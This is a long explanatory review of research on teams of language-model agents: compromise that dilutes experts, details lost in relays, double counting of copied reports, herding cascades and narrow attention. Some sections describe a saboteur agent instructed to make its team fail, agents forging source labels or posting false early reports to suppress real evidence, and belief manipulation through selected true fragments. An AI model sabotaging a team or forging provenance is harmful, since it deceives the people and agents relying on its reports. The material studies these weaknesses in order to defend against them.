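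Pappu and colleagues divide the team's loss into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when the researchers name the expert. The leveraging gap is how far the team still falls short of the expert even with the expert named. On the Moon task, naming the expert made no real difference, so the leveraging gap made up almost all of the loss of about 10 places. The yacht task gave a similar result. On the student president task, the two gaps were about the same size.

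Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so the discussion itself wasn't the problem. It occurred even though the teams had instructions to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. A program also searched for better instructions for the Moon task. The best it found was to copy the expert exactly, which reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6 in that test.

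Transcripts suggest what went wrong. In one discussion of the Moon task, a non-expert suggested moving a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and that spacesuits control their own temperature. Another non-expert praised these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label moves such as compromising and deferring in 30 transcripts for each task. Teams that compromised more fell further short of the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student president task. Teams did better when non-experts deferred and worse when the expert gave way. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but too weakly to be statistically significant. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, but they are consistent with the finding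 that telling teams who the expert was didn't help.

### Why larger teams can do worse

Among teams of two, four and eight agents, larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three tasks. Pappu and colleagues attribute this to more compromise in larger teams, but they measured only the teams' accuracy at each size, not how often the agents compromised.

Compromise alone wouldn't necessarily make larger teams worse. Suppose a team takes a plain average of its members' estimates, and the expert's estimate has a standard error of 10 while every other member's has a standard error of 40.

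| Team size | Error if the non-experts err independently | Error if the non-experts all make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 13.3 | 35.0 |

Larger teams get worse only if the non-experts tend to be wrong in the same way. That is likely here, since the non-experts were copies of one or two models with no special information. Adding more copies gave the same misconceptions more weight. A team of unrelated models might decline less as it grew, but mixing Claude and GPT agents wasn't enough to remove the decline.

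### The loss of 6.3% to 41.1%

The same researchers also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. For each question, they named as the expert a member who had answered correctly alone or, if nobody had, the model that was most accurate on that benchmark. They didn't normally tell the team that the expert's answer was right.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
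|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The paper's main finding is that teams lose 6.3% to 41.1% of their best member's performance. The "best member" here is an imaginary agent that picks a right answer whenever anyone on the team has one. Compared with the best actual model, teams that didn't know who the expert was lost between 0.5 and 10.5 percentage points. The abstract and conclusion also apply the 6.3% to 41.1% range to teams that knew who the expert was, but those figures come from teams that didn't. Teams that knew lost 3.7% to 24.2%.

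The imaginary agent is a demanding standard because it gets credit for lucky guesses. If four agents guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 68% chance that at least one is right, but nobody reading their answers could tell which one. On the other hand, teams that knew which agent was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks partly because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert.

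These results only partly support the claim that agents mainly fail to use an expert they have identified. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half the gap to the last column. On MATH-500, it added 12 points and left a gap of 4. On those three benchmarks, agents had more trouble finding the expert than using it. The reverse was true on the other two benchmarks and on the survival tasks.

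One reason may be that a short answer leaves little room for compromise. Agents can put a heater in eighth place when the expert ranks it lower, but they can't choose an option halfway between B and C. The ticket thread allows compromise, as the survival tasks do, because an agent can always move its forecast a little closer to everyone else's.

### Compromise and resistance to sabotage

Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly, while the other agents had no special information. On the Moon and yacht tasks, the team's error hardly rose. The researchers suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. But they ran only three discussions per condition, and a majority vote would limit one saboteur's influence even if the agents never compromised.

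There is a trade-off for a team that doesn't know which kind of outlier it has. Suppose that one agent's estimate is far from everyone else's, and that it is right with probability p. Otherwise the group is right. If the team moves a fraction w of the way to the outlier, its average squared error is proportional to

p × (1 − w)² + (1 − p) × w²

This is smallest when w equals p, so compromise is sensible when the team is unsure whom to believe. For example, a team that thinks the outlier has a 30% chance of being right should move 30% of the way.

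If the team learns that the outlier is an expert, p rises, and w should rise too. On the Moon task, naming the expert raised p without improving the team's ranking. A team that made better use of reliable information about its members could follow its experts more closely without giving saboteurs more influence.

The team's safety then depends on whoever supplies that information. If an instruction to copy the expert exactly named the saboteur, a team that followed it would adopt the saboteur's answer, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* shows how easily an unverified credential can increase an agent's influence. Pappu and colleagues didn't test teams with both an expert and a saboteur, or teams that were told the wrong name. Those tests would show how much safety a team gives up by deferring.

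### Judging peers by their record

How far an agent should move toward a genuine expert's estimate depends on how reliable its own source is. In the ticket thread, A should move less than B because A's source is better. The same applies to questions with two options. If an agent that is right 60% of the time disagrees with an expert who is independently right 80% of the time, the agent has only a 27% chance of being right. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 69% chance and should keep its answer.

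An agent therefore needs to know how accurate it and its peers are, and a record of earlier answers can help it judge its peers. Weng and colleagues tested this by giving the scripted peers a history of five earlier questions. In the Trust version, the peers answered all five correctly, then got the final question wrong. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 37.9% of the questions it could answer correctly alone, compared with 24.4% when the peers had no history. The rate rose from 14.7% to 44.4% for Llama3-70B, but fell from 39.7% to 28.4% for Gemma2-27B.

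Many of these errors are reasonable. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how accurate its peers are and treats six peers that always agree as one source. After the peers get five out of five questions right, the agent should put the probability that their next answer is right at 6/7, or 86%. An agent less accurate than this would usually do better by following them. It goes wrong in this test only because the researchers made a reliable source fail on the question that counts.

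In the Doubt version, the peers were wrong on the five earlier questions and right on the last. Llama3-70B then gave wrong answers to 69.9% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, although it would have been correct whether it kept its own answer or followed its peers. In one example, it reasoned its way to the right answer and still chose a wrong one. This is distrust of the peers rather than conformity, although Weng and colleagues include it in their conformity rate.

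Whether so much distrust makes sense depends on how many options there are. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and gives its peers a 1/7 chance of being right after they have given five wrong answers. If the question has two options and the peers agree with the agent, its answer has a 28% chance of being right. With five equally tempting options, the chance is 61%, and the agent should keep its answer. Agreement from a source that is nearly always wrong is good evidence against an answer when there are two options, but much weaker evidence when the source could have made several other mistakes.

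The tested models also had to work out their peers' records without being told which earlier answers were right. A model that can't solve the earlier questions can't tell a good record from a bad one, so the agents that most need help are the worst at finding out whom to ask. Giving agents the verified outcomes of past forecasts would avoid this problem. In the ticket thread, for example, the channel could show each week's actual number of tickets beside what A, B and E had predicted.

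Asking agents to double-check their answers has had mixed results. When Weng and colleagues did this, Llama3-70B's error rate in the Trust version fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2-72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. When double-checking, Qwen2-72B tended to abandon its own answer for the majority's.

The models' explanations of their own behaviour are little help in choosing a remedy. Weng and colleagues picked 514 cases in which other agents had apparently swayed a model and asked the model why it had given its answer. Llama3-70B's explanations acknowledged the others' influence in 63% of its cases, and Qwen2-72B's did so in 3%.

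## What happens when estimates are passed on and repeated?

When agents relay only what seems important, an estimate can lose its margin of error and its source in a single step. Strong models keep nearly everything if instructed to. Readers may mistake a relayed estimate for new evidence if its source is missing, and some models give three copies of a report much more weight than one. Telling a model to count each source once makes some estimates more accurate and others less accurate.

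### What survives a hundred relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) played the telephone game with copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash. The first agent read a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and was told to share "the important parts" with the next agent, which saw only that message and received the same instruction. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 steps each and tracked 26 details of the article.

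By the end, the messages had shrunk to about 50 words and contained 8.8 of the 26 details on average. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

| Detail | Chains in which it survived |
|---|---|
| The city's name | 100% |
| Sums of money and quantities | over 50% |
| The city council's name | 50% |
| Dates | 35% |
| The 6–3 vote | 30% |
| People's names | 25% to 50% |
| Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges and durations | under 25% |

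B's forecast of 140 tickets is a quantity, and quantities usually survived being passed on. "Give or take 20" is closer to a hedge, and about half of the hedges were gone after the first relay. Few workplace messages pass through 100 agents, but this loss is quick enough to affect a thread with one or two relays.

The lost details didn't come back when the researchers asked a final agent to write the message up for a human reader. People who read the relayed texts found them more polished and credible than the originals but remembered the facts less well. A reader may therefore have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

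Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested whether relaying makes claims sound more certain. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different degrees of confidence. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, they had all moved to about 4.4, so relaying made tentative claims firmer and overconfident ones milder.

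This convergence would be harmful in the ticket thread even though it removes exaggeration. If relays make A's log and B's survey sound equally reliable, a reader no longer has a reason to give the log more weight.

Relays can also drop the information about who holds which opinion. A third text described three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three remained on average, judging by the keywords in the messages, and the texts had become more likely to present the issue as a framework than as a disagreement. A similar relay in the ticket thread might turn "A says 100 and B says 140" into "forecasts range from 100 to 140", which keeps both numbers but no longer shows which one came from the log.

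### A forecast without its margin

Suppose a newcomer reads A's post and C's relay of B's post. C writes only "140", so the newcomer has to guess how precise that number is. If C had written "B's survey gives 140, give or take 20", the right forecast would have been 108 tickets.

If the newcomer assumes that the unknown source is as precise as A's log, it will forecast 120 and report a standard error of 7.1. The actual standard error is 11.2, so its 95% intervals would contain the true number only about 78% of the time, and it would have done better to read A's post alone. A more cautious newcomer might assume a standard error of 40 for that source and forecast 102, which gives the survey too little weight.

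### Relays that must keep everything

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found much smaller losses. Each message described a task using 12 facts, such as who was responsible, the size of the budget and what the team must not do. Six agents received the message in turn, and each had to restate all of it in an assigned format. A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, then tried to answer 12 questions from the last message.

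When DeepSeek-v4-flash also did the relaying, it could still answer at least 97.3% of the questions, whatever the format. Asking each agent to first analyse which part of the task was most urgent changed the results by at most 1.4 percentage points. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept only 61% to 82% of the facts.

The best format was ordinary prose with an instruction to include every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word. The strong model lost nothing with it, and the small model kept 96% of the facts after one relay and 82% after six. When the small model had to use six fixed headings in JSON, a data format, it lost 20% of the facts at the first relay but only about 5 percentage points more over the next five. It had difficulty filling in the form, but it copied a completed form more reliably than it copied prose.

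The two studies may well disagree because their instructions differed. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents were asked for the important parts, so they had to leave something out, while Zeng's had to reissue everything. The studies also used different models. The length of the chains doesn't explain the disagreement, since Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents were already losing hedges at the first step.

Neither result shows that strong models will preserve uncertainty if told to relay faithfully. Zeng's facts included deadlines and budgets, but no statements of doubt. An instruction to keep numbers word for word would probably preserve "give or take 20", but it might not preserve B's remark that many customers seemed to misunderstand the survey.

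### Faithful relays also preserve errors

Zeng then planted errors in the small model's chains. After the third relay, a program replaced the name of the person in charge with another plausible name. Three relays later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. In parallel chains without the error, the right name survived in 86% to 100%.

The agents couldn't have corrected this error, because nothing else in the message showed who was in charge. They might be able to catch an error that conflicts with the rest of a message. For example, if B had written that 140 was 40% more than last week's 100, an agent could notice that a relay had changed the 140 to 104. Zeng did not test errors of this kind. The wrong name caused no detectable loss of the other 11 facts, but an error in a fact that others depend on could do more damage.

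When information is missing from a team's final answer, a researcher needs to know which agent lost it. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) checks for each fact at four points: the text the sources returned, the workers' messages, the evidence available to the lead agent, and the final report. If a fact reached the lead but isn't in the report, stricter relay instructions for the workers won't help.

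### Copies under different names

When C relays "140", the number also looks like the result of a second survey. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how models respond to copies, using claims about invented people that no model could know to be true or false. A model read one or more news reports of a claim and judged whether it was true. The table shows how often the models accepted false claims.

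| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Two extra copies of a report should not make a model accept more claims. They made Llama and phi4 accept many more, while the increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant. Flash already accepted nearly all the claims after one report, so its acceptance rate could hardly rise.

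The sources named on the copies also mattered. When all three copies named the same news outlet instead of three different ones, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. In a channel, C and D post under their own names, which is more misleading than if the copies all carried one name.

Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, so they weren't simply counting copies. Llama also accepted fewer claims when the three reports were worded differently, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim in that case. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have treated the different wording as a sign that the reports were independent, though different wording doesn't make them so.

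The note about the shared source had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell to zero, when it should have returned to 64%, the rate for one report. This is partly because the model had to answer true or false. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of claims after a single report and was unsure about every claim that came with the note.

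It's hard to say what any of these rates should have been, since the prompts didn't specify how reliable the news outlets were.

### A test with an exact answer

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) avoided that problem by generating the reports from known probabilities. Each case has a yes-or-no question and two sources, and each source produces three reports. A source's answer has some chance of being wrong, and each report has some chance of reversing that answer. They adjusted these two probabilities together so that each report had a 65% chance of being right, while the correlation between reports from the same source varied from 0 to 1.

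The prompt gives all the probabilities and identifies the source of each report, so there is an exact answer. When the correlation is 0.3, a source is right 74.9% of the time, and a report reverses it 19.9% of the time. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely at the start and that all three reports from one source say yes. If the true answer is yes, the chance of this happening is

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

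The first term covers a correct source that no report reversed, and the second covers a wrong source that every report reversed. If the true answer is no, the chance is

0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

The probability of yes is therefore 0.387 / (0.387 + 0.135), or 74%. It would be 86% if the three reports were independent and 65% if all three were copies of one report.

The next table gives the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

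| Correlation between the reports | Exact weight | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Opus and Sol were almost perfect. Haiku gave three copies nearly the weight of three independent reports, but it also overreacted to independent reports, so only part of its error is double counting. The same is true of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model that gave three copies a weight of 5.5. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting probability.

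Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. So the difference may come from reasoning as well as from the models themselves.

The strong models' success also depended on knowing the numbers. In a follow-up on 998 cases, the researchers replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description and withheld the probabilities behind it. Opus then came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. With the numbers, both had done so in all 998. The models could no longer calculate the exact answer, so not all of these misses are mistakes. Nobody in the ticket thread says how closely C's errors match B's, so even a model that can do the calculation would have to estimate that input.

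People also make this mistake. Bara cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which people systematically counted information from a common source more than once.

### Telling models to count each source once

Shao and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, telling the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is correct when the later reports are copies, but it discards information when they are partly independent. The table shows how far Haiku's probabilities typically were from the exact ones, in percentage points.

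| Correlation between the reports | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with the instruction | A model that follows it perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 0 |

The instruction corrected almost all of Haiku's error when the reports were copies, but nearly doubled its error when they were independent. Opus and Sol were already right without the instruction. They followed it exactly, and their typical error with independent reports rose from almost nothing to 21 points.

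Luna's error on the independent reports fell from 28 points to 25, although Luna rarely followed the instruction. Its answer matched the rule's in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability. Whether a model follows an instruction about copies therefore doesn't show whether its estimates have improved.

A gentler note told the model not to count copies as new information and not to ignore separate reports from one source, since those may add something. The note did almost no harm, but it barely helped Haiku, the model that needed it most. With copies, Haiku's typical error fell only from 18 points to 17.

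*Copies or Sources?* (2026), by Gao, Li and colleagues, also measures how models count restated evidence. It compares their answers with an exact calculation for independent sensors, using both copies and model-written summaries. According to Shao and colleagues, it found that statements about sources can make models respond less to documents that really are distinct. The reduction was 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or about one to three percentage points for a probability near 50%.

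An instruction to count each source once is therefore most useful when the experimenter or channel owner knows that the extra messages are relays. In the ticket thread, the instruction would remove the excess weight on B's 140.

### When repetition uses up an agent's time

Copies can also affect what an agent reads. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built networks in which agents look for evidence by moving from one item to another. One study can appear in several places, such as a result, a conclusion and a table entry. The 800 claims are fictional. The researchers varied the number of studies separately from the number of paths leading to them.

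Some models first saw all the evidence at once and gave a probability that the claim was true.

| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, one path each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Repeating one study raised Qwen3-4B's confidence almost as much as adding four more studies did. The repetition made Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini less confident. Yet when asked how many studies there were, Qwen3-8B counted the single study as five. So a model's count of its sources doesn't reliably show how much weight it gives them.

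In another test, agents had to find the evidence themselves and could make only six moves. One study supported the claim and one opposed it. When the researchers added four more paths to the supporting study, the share of moves that returned to evidence already seen rose by 6 to 39 percentage points across all four models. Accuracy fell by 62 points for GPT-5-mini but rose by 30 for Qwen3-8B.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for finding different sources and penalties for returning to the same one. Its accuracy on the synthetic claims rose by 41.5 points and it repeated itself much less. But it stopped earlier, and in cases with six available sources it reached about a third of them, down from more than four fifths before training. Its accuracy on real scientific claims fell. An agent in a long channel could similarly learn to skip repeated posts and miss a new one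 among them.

### Recognising copies from their wording

The simplest way to remove copies is to look for similar text. Metales and colleagues tested such a program on news articles. It caught 92% of reprints that had been cut and lightly edited, but none of the articles that language models had reworded. This is a serious weakness in a channel of agents, where rewording another agent's message takes almost no effort.

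A second program looked for people, places and organisations that didn't appear in an earlier, similar report. It was very good at distinguishing rewritten copies from 100 independent reports of the same events. The researchers used both programs to show a model only one report from each group of suspected copies. Before this filtering, phi4 had accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims inserted into real articles. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were copies and 14% when they were rewrites. Its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points.

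But phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims when the rewrites contained invented details. The second program also recognised only 17% of real articles that came from a shared source. A made-up name can make a copy look like new reporting, and a journalist who adds a local quotation to an agency story may still rely on the agency for the main claim.

Bara varied the wording of reports separately from the number of sources behind them. A program that grouped similar reports found 1.4 more groups on average when the wording changed, but only 0.04 more when the number of sources quadrupled. The program was grouping reports by how they were written, which is a poor guide to where their evidence came from.

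Agents can still accept a false conclusion when a reviewer has access to the original material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studied agents that read the same feed of true fragments and could draw a false conclusion from them. They accepted the false conclusion more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge checked their conclusions against the original material. The paper suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent has added. This record would show when several explanations depend on the same unsupported step.

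### Recording sources and discounting repeats

The exact calculation needs a record of the evidence behind each post. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) represents this evidence as a set of original observations. Each post's set includes the observations behind any earlier posts it uses, plus any new ones. C's post uses B's survey and adds no new observations, so it doesn't change the exact answer.

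Readers also have to decide how much to discount posts that share an observation but are not exact copies. *Split the Labor* (2026) groups dependent sources into blocks and combines their evidence with a separate calculation instead of the language model. The calculation weights each block by its effective sample size.

B, C and D form one block. If their posts are exact copies, the block counts as one survey, and the newcomer's forecast is the ideal 108.3. Even a rough discount improves the forecast in this thread. If the newcomer wrongly sets the correlation between the three posts at 0.5, its forecast is 110.8, much closer to the ideal than the 116.3 it would get by treating all the posts as independent.

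The formula for effective sample size is approximate for yes-or-no reports. In Shao's cases with a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports count as 1.9 independent ones under the formula, but the exact value is 1.7. This error is small compared with that of counting them as three.

Just arranging reports under source headings did much less, hardly changing the average accuracy of Shao's four main models. At a correlation of 0.3, it made Haiku less accurate and Luna more accurate. The headings added no information because the original prompt already identified the source of every report. In a thread that hides its sources, grouping the messages correctly would give readers new information.

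### Wrong and forged labels

A relay may drop the labels inside messages, and an agent can lie in them, just as with the rest of the text. C could falsely claim to have run its own survey, or D could falsely claim that E had copied A, which would make readers ignore the evidence from E's calendar.

In Metales and colleagues' tests, a false note that three copies were independent didn't significantly increase any model's acceptance of false claims. This is only mildly reassuring, because three of the four models already accepted at least 76% of the claims without the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the opposite label, accepting 36% of the claims instead of 100% when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story. Someone could suppress separate reports by attaching that note to them. The models that respond best to accurate labels may therefore be the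 easiest to mislead with forged ones.

A dishonest agent can also exploit the rule of keeping only the earliest report. If it posts a false version of B's survey before B does, the rule keeps the false version and discards B's own post.

Forgery is harder if the channel's software, rather than the agents, records who posted what and which messages each agent had read. C then couldn't hide that it had seen B's post. But the record can't show whether C used that post or got the survey another way. It would also be wrong to treat every agent that had read B's post as a copy of B, since A reads it before its second turn and still has its own log.

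Bara points out that even a trustworthy record of sources isn't enough to decide how much weight to give each message, because it doesn't show how often agents misread a shared source in the same way.

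## How does one error become the belief of the group?

An error can become a group's belief when agents copy earlier answers and stop adding their own information. This can happen even among agents that reason perfectly, if they see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. In experiments with language models, a few early choices shaped what hundreds of later agents recommended, and a false notice given to one central agent reached its whole team. More capable models were usually less affected.

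### How a cascade starts

The theory comes from two economics papers published in 1992. Suppose agents take turns posting whether more than 120 tickets will arrive next week. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each agent has an independent private signal that is right 70% of the time. Agents can read all earlier posts, but each post contains only "yes" or "no". An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

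In this example, the right answer is no, but the first two agents get misleading signals.

| Agent | Its own signal | Signals it knows or can infer | Chance of yes | What it posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | one yes | 70% | yes |
| 2 | yes | two yes | 84.5% | yes |
| 3 | no | two yes, one no | 70% | yes |
| 4 | no | two yes, one no | 70% | yes |

Agent 3 can tell from the first two posts that both signals were yes. Its own signal is no, which cancels one of them and leaves one yes, so it should still post yes. It would also have posted yes if its signal had been yes, so agent 4 learns nothing from its post. Agent 4 is therefore in the same position as agent 3, and so is every agent after it.

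Herding occurs when agents follow earlier agents and their own signals no longer affect the outcome much. It becomes a cascade when each copied choice influences the next agent to copy too.

In 9% of cases, the first two agents are both wrong. If they disagree, their signals cancel and the next two agents start over. The group settles on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time, however many agents it has. If 101 agents each posted their own signal and then voted, the group would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

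Perfect reasoners know that the cascade is based on only two signals, so they never become very sure of it. But an agent that mistakes every post for a new signal would be 99.98% sure after ten "yes" posts, when the posts justify only 84.5%.

### What changes when agents can give reasons

In a thread, agent 3 could write, "Yes, but my own signal was no." Agent 4 would then know of two yes signals and two no signals, including its own. With the evidence balanced, it would post no, and the cascade would end.

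Posting probabilities also prevents the cascade. Agent 3 should post 70% if its signal is no and 92.7% if its signal is yes, so readers can work out which signal it had. This kind of cascade can start only if readers can't tell a reluctant yes from a confident one.

Threads are therefore less prone to cascades in principle, but only if agents post their evidence. Agents in HiddenBench often left out facts that no other agent had, and in the ticket thread, C and D posted 140 without saying where it came from. A channel where agents mostly vote, approve or repeat a number is close to the classical case.

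### Thirteen models and 48 songs

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents see only a count of earlier choices. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. In some markets, people could see how often others had downloaded each song, and this led them to download the already popular songs more.

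In the new version, each agent had a short profile that listed its favourite genres. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Its recommendations were added to the counts before the next agent's turn.

Every model took part in 17 separate "worlds", all of which started with no recommendations:

| Condition | Worlds | Agents in each | What the agents saw |
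|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles sorted by count, with counts |

With 13 models, this came to 168,480 agents. The independent world showed how appealing each song was to a model that had no information about what others had chosen.

The researchers compared the worlds using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another. For each song, it multiplies the song's share in the influence world by the logarithm of the ratio between that share and the song's share in the independent world, and adds up the results. If two songs each get half the recommendations in the independent world, a 60–40 split in the influence world has a divergence of 0.02 and an 80–20 split has one of 0.19.

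On average, the agents' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Divergence grows faster than the shares move, so these ratios are larger than the differences in shares behind them. In the example, the shares moved three times as far in the second split as in the first, but the divergence was almost ten times as large.

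Early choices had a lasting effect. The choices of a world's first 30 agents predicted later agents' choices better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 under weak influence. Among people, early choices were the better predictor only under strong influence. The eight worlds of a single model also ended up with different popular songs, although the model's recommendations were very stable when agents chose independently.

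People's cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with social influence, popularity matched independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Under weak influence, for example, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among agents, the direction of the change varied by model and world, and under strong influence the change averaged close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that the agents might still have corrected themselves in a longer run.

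More capable models herded less. Divergence correlated with a model's score on a general index of ability at −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as people. But the models that herded less didn't reliably correct themselves either.

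The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to songs by real bands and downloaded them, whereas agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also chose how many songs to sample, while each agent had to pick exactly four. When the researchers let agents pick 12, the divergence and the differences between worlds shrank, but the main patterns remained.

It's also hard to call these outcomes errors, because there is no correct answer to which song is best. The experiment shows that a count of earlier choices can lead a group to a different verdict from the one its members would reach independently. The agents exchanged no messages, so none of them could explain why a popular song was bad. Agents in a thread could, which might help the group correct itself more often, but persuasive messages might also add to the pressure to follow earlier choices and make correction less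 frequent.

### When agents attend to only a few sources

An agent that could pick only four songs couldn't recommend the other 44, however good they were. Limited attention can similarly keep an agent from using good messages in a thread. Liu and colleagues distinguish between exposure, meaning whose messages reach an agent, and realised influence, meaning how much weight the agent gives each of those messages.

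In their model, each source has a score for each reader. The score is the reader's exposure to the source multiplied by the source's "social power", which is higher if influential agents read it. The reader then divides its attention in proportion to

score^(1/width)

where the width says how evenly attention is spread. Suppose that an agent reads three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Width | First source | Second source | Third source |
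|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (narrow) | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 (wide) | 39% | 33% | 29% |

Narrow attention is dangerous when everyone's top source is the same. Suppose the other agents all attend almost entirely to one hub, and the hub attends almost entirely to one of them. If they keep averaging, the final estimate depends almost entirely on those two agents' first signals, so the effective sample size is about 2 however large the group is.

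More exactly, let ρ (rho) be the largest share of attention that any agent gives to sources other than its favourite. The effective sample size can't exceed

2 / (1 − ρ)²

This is 2.5 if ρ is 10% and 8 if ρ is 50%. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the group, but agents in a larger group may have more sources to read, and their attention must then be narrower to keep ρ low.

Wide attention removes this limit but doesn't guarantee good pooling. The earlier group of 100 agents that all read a coordinator has an effective sample size of only 8.5, even though its members weight everything they read equally. When attention is mutual, wide attention makes full use of everyone's signals only if all the agents have the same number of connections.

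Liu and colleagues use the Friedkin-Johnsen rule and call λ the "anchoring weight". But λ multiplies the peers' estimates, not the agent's first estimate, so a higher anchoring weight means the agent is less anchored.

To test the model, Liu and colleagues gave HiddenBench tasks to groups of 24 agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They fixed the hub on a wrong answer and stopped it from reading anyone else. The groups were right 9% of the time with narrow attention and 73% of the time with wide attention. When the hub was no longer fixed on a wrong answer, accuracy did not collapse.

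However, the width in this test was a setting in the researchers' software, not a property of the language model. The software showed each agent only the messages from the peers that made up 90% of its calculated attention. At the narrow setting, an agent might see only the hub's message. The test shows that agents do badly when they hear only from one wrong source, but it doesn't show how narrowly language models attend when they can see every message. To find that out, an experimenter would have to show agents the whole thread and estimate how much weight they give each post.

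### Making influence equal

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that gives every source a penalty. It divides each reader's weight on a source by that source's penalty, then rescales the reader's weights to add up to 1. After each round, it multiplies the source's penalty by the total attention the source received. If a hub gets the equivalent of 20 agents' full attention, its penalty rises twentyfold, and readers shift weight to other sources. The penalties stop changing when every source receives one agent's worth of attention.

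At that point, the group's average estimate gives every agent's first signal the same weight. In the HiddenBench test with narrow attention, adjusting prices once per round raised accuracy from 10% to 61%. It helped less in Werewolf, a game in which villagers must identify a hidden enemy. Accuracy there rose from 5% to 18%.

Equal influence is the right goal only if the agents' signals are independent and equally precise. Liu and colleagues describe a version that weights agents by precision, but it requires knowing how precise each agent's source is.

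The remedy also gives equal influence to each agent rather than to each source of evidence. If C and D take part in the ticket thread, B's survey has as much influence as it does in a plain average of the five posts. Pricing can stop a loud agent from dominating a channel, but it can't stop a survey from doing so when three agents have posted it.

### Planting an error in a working team

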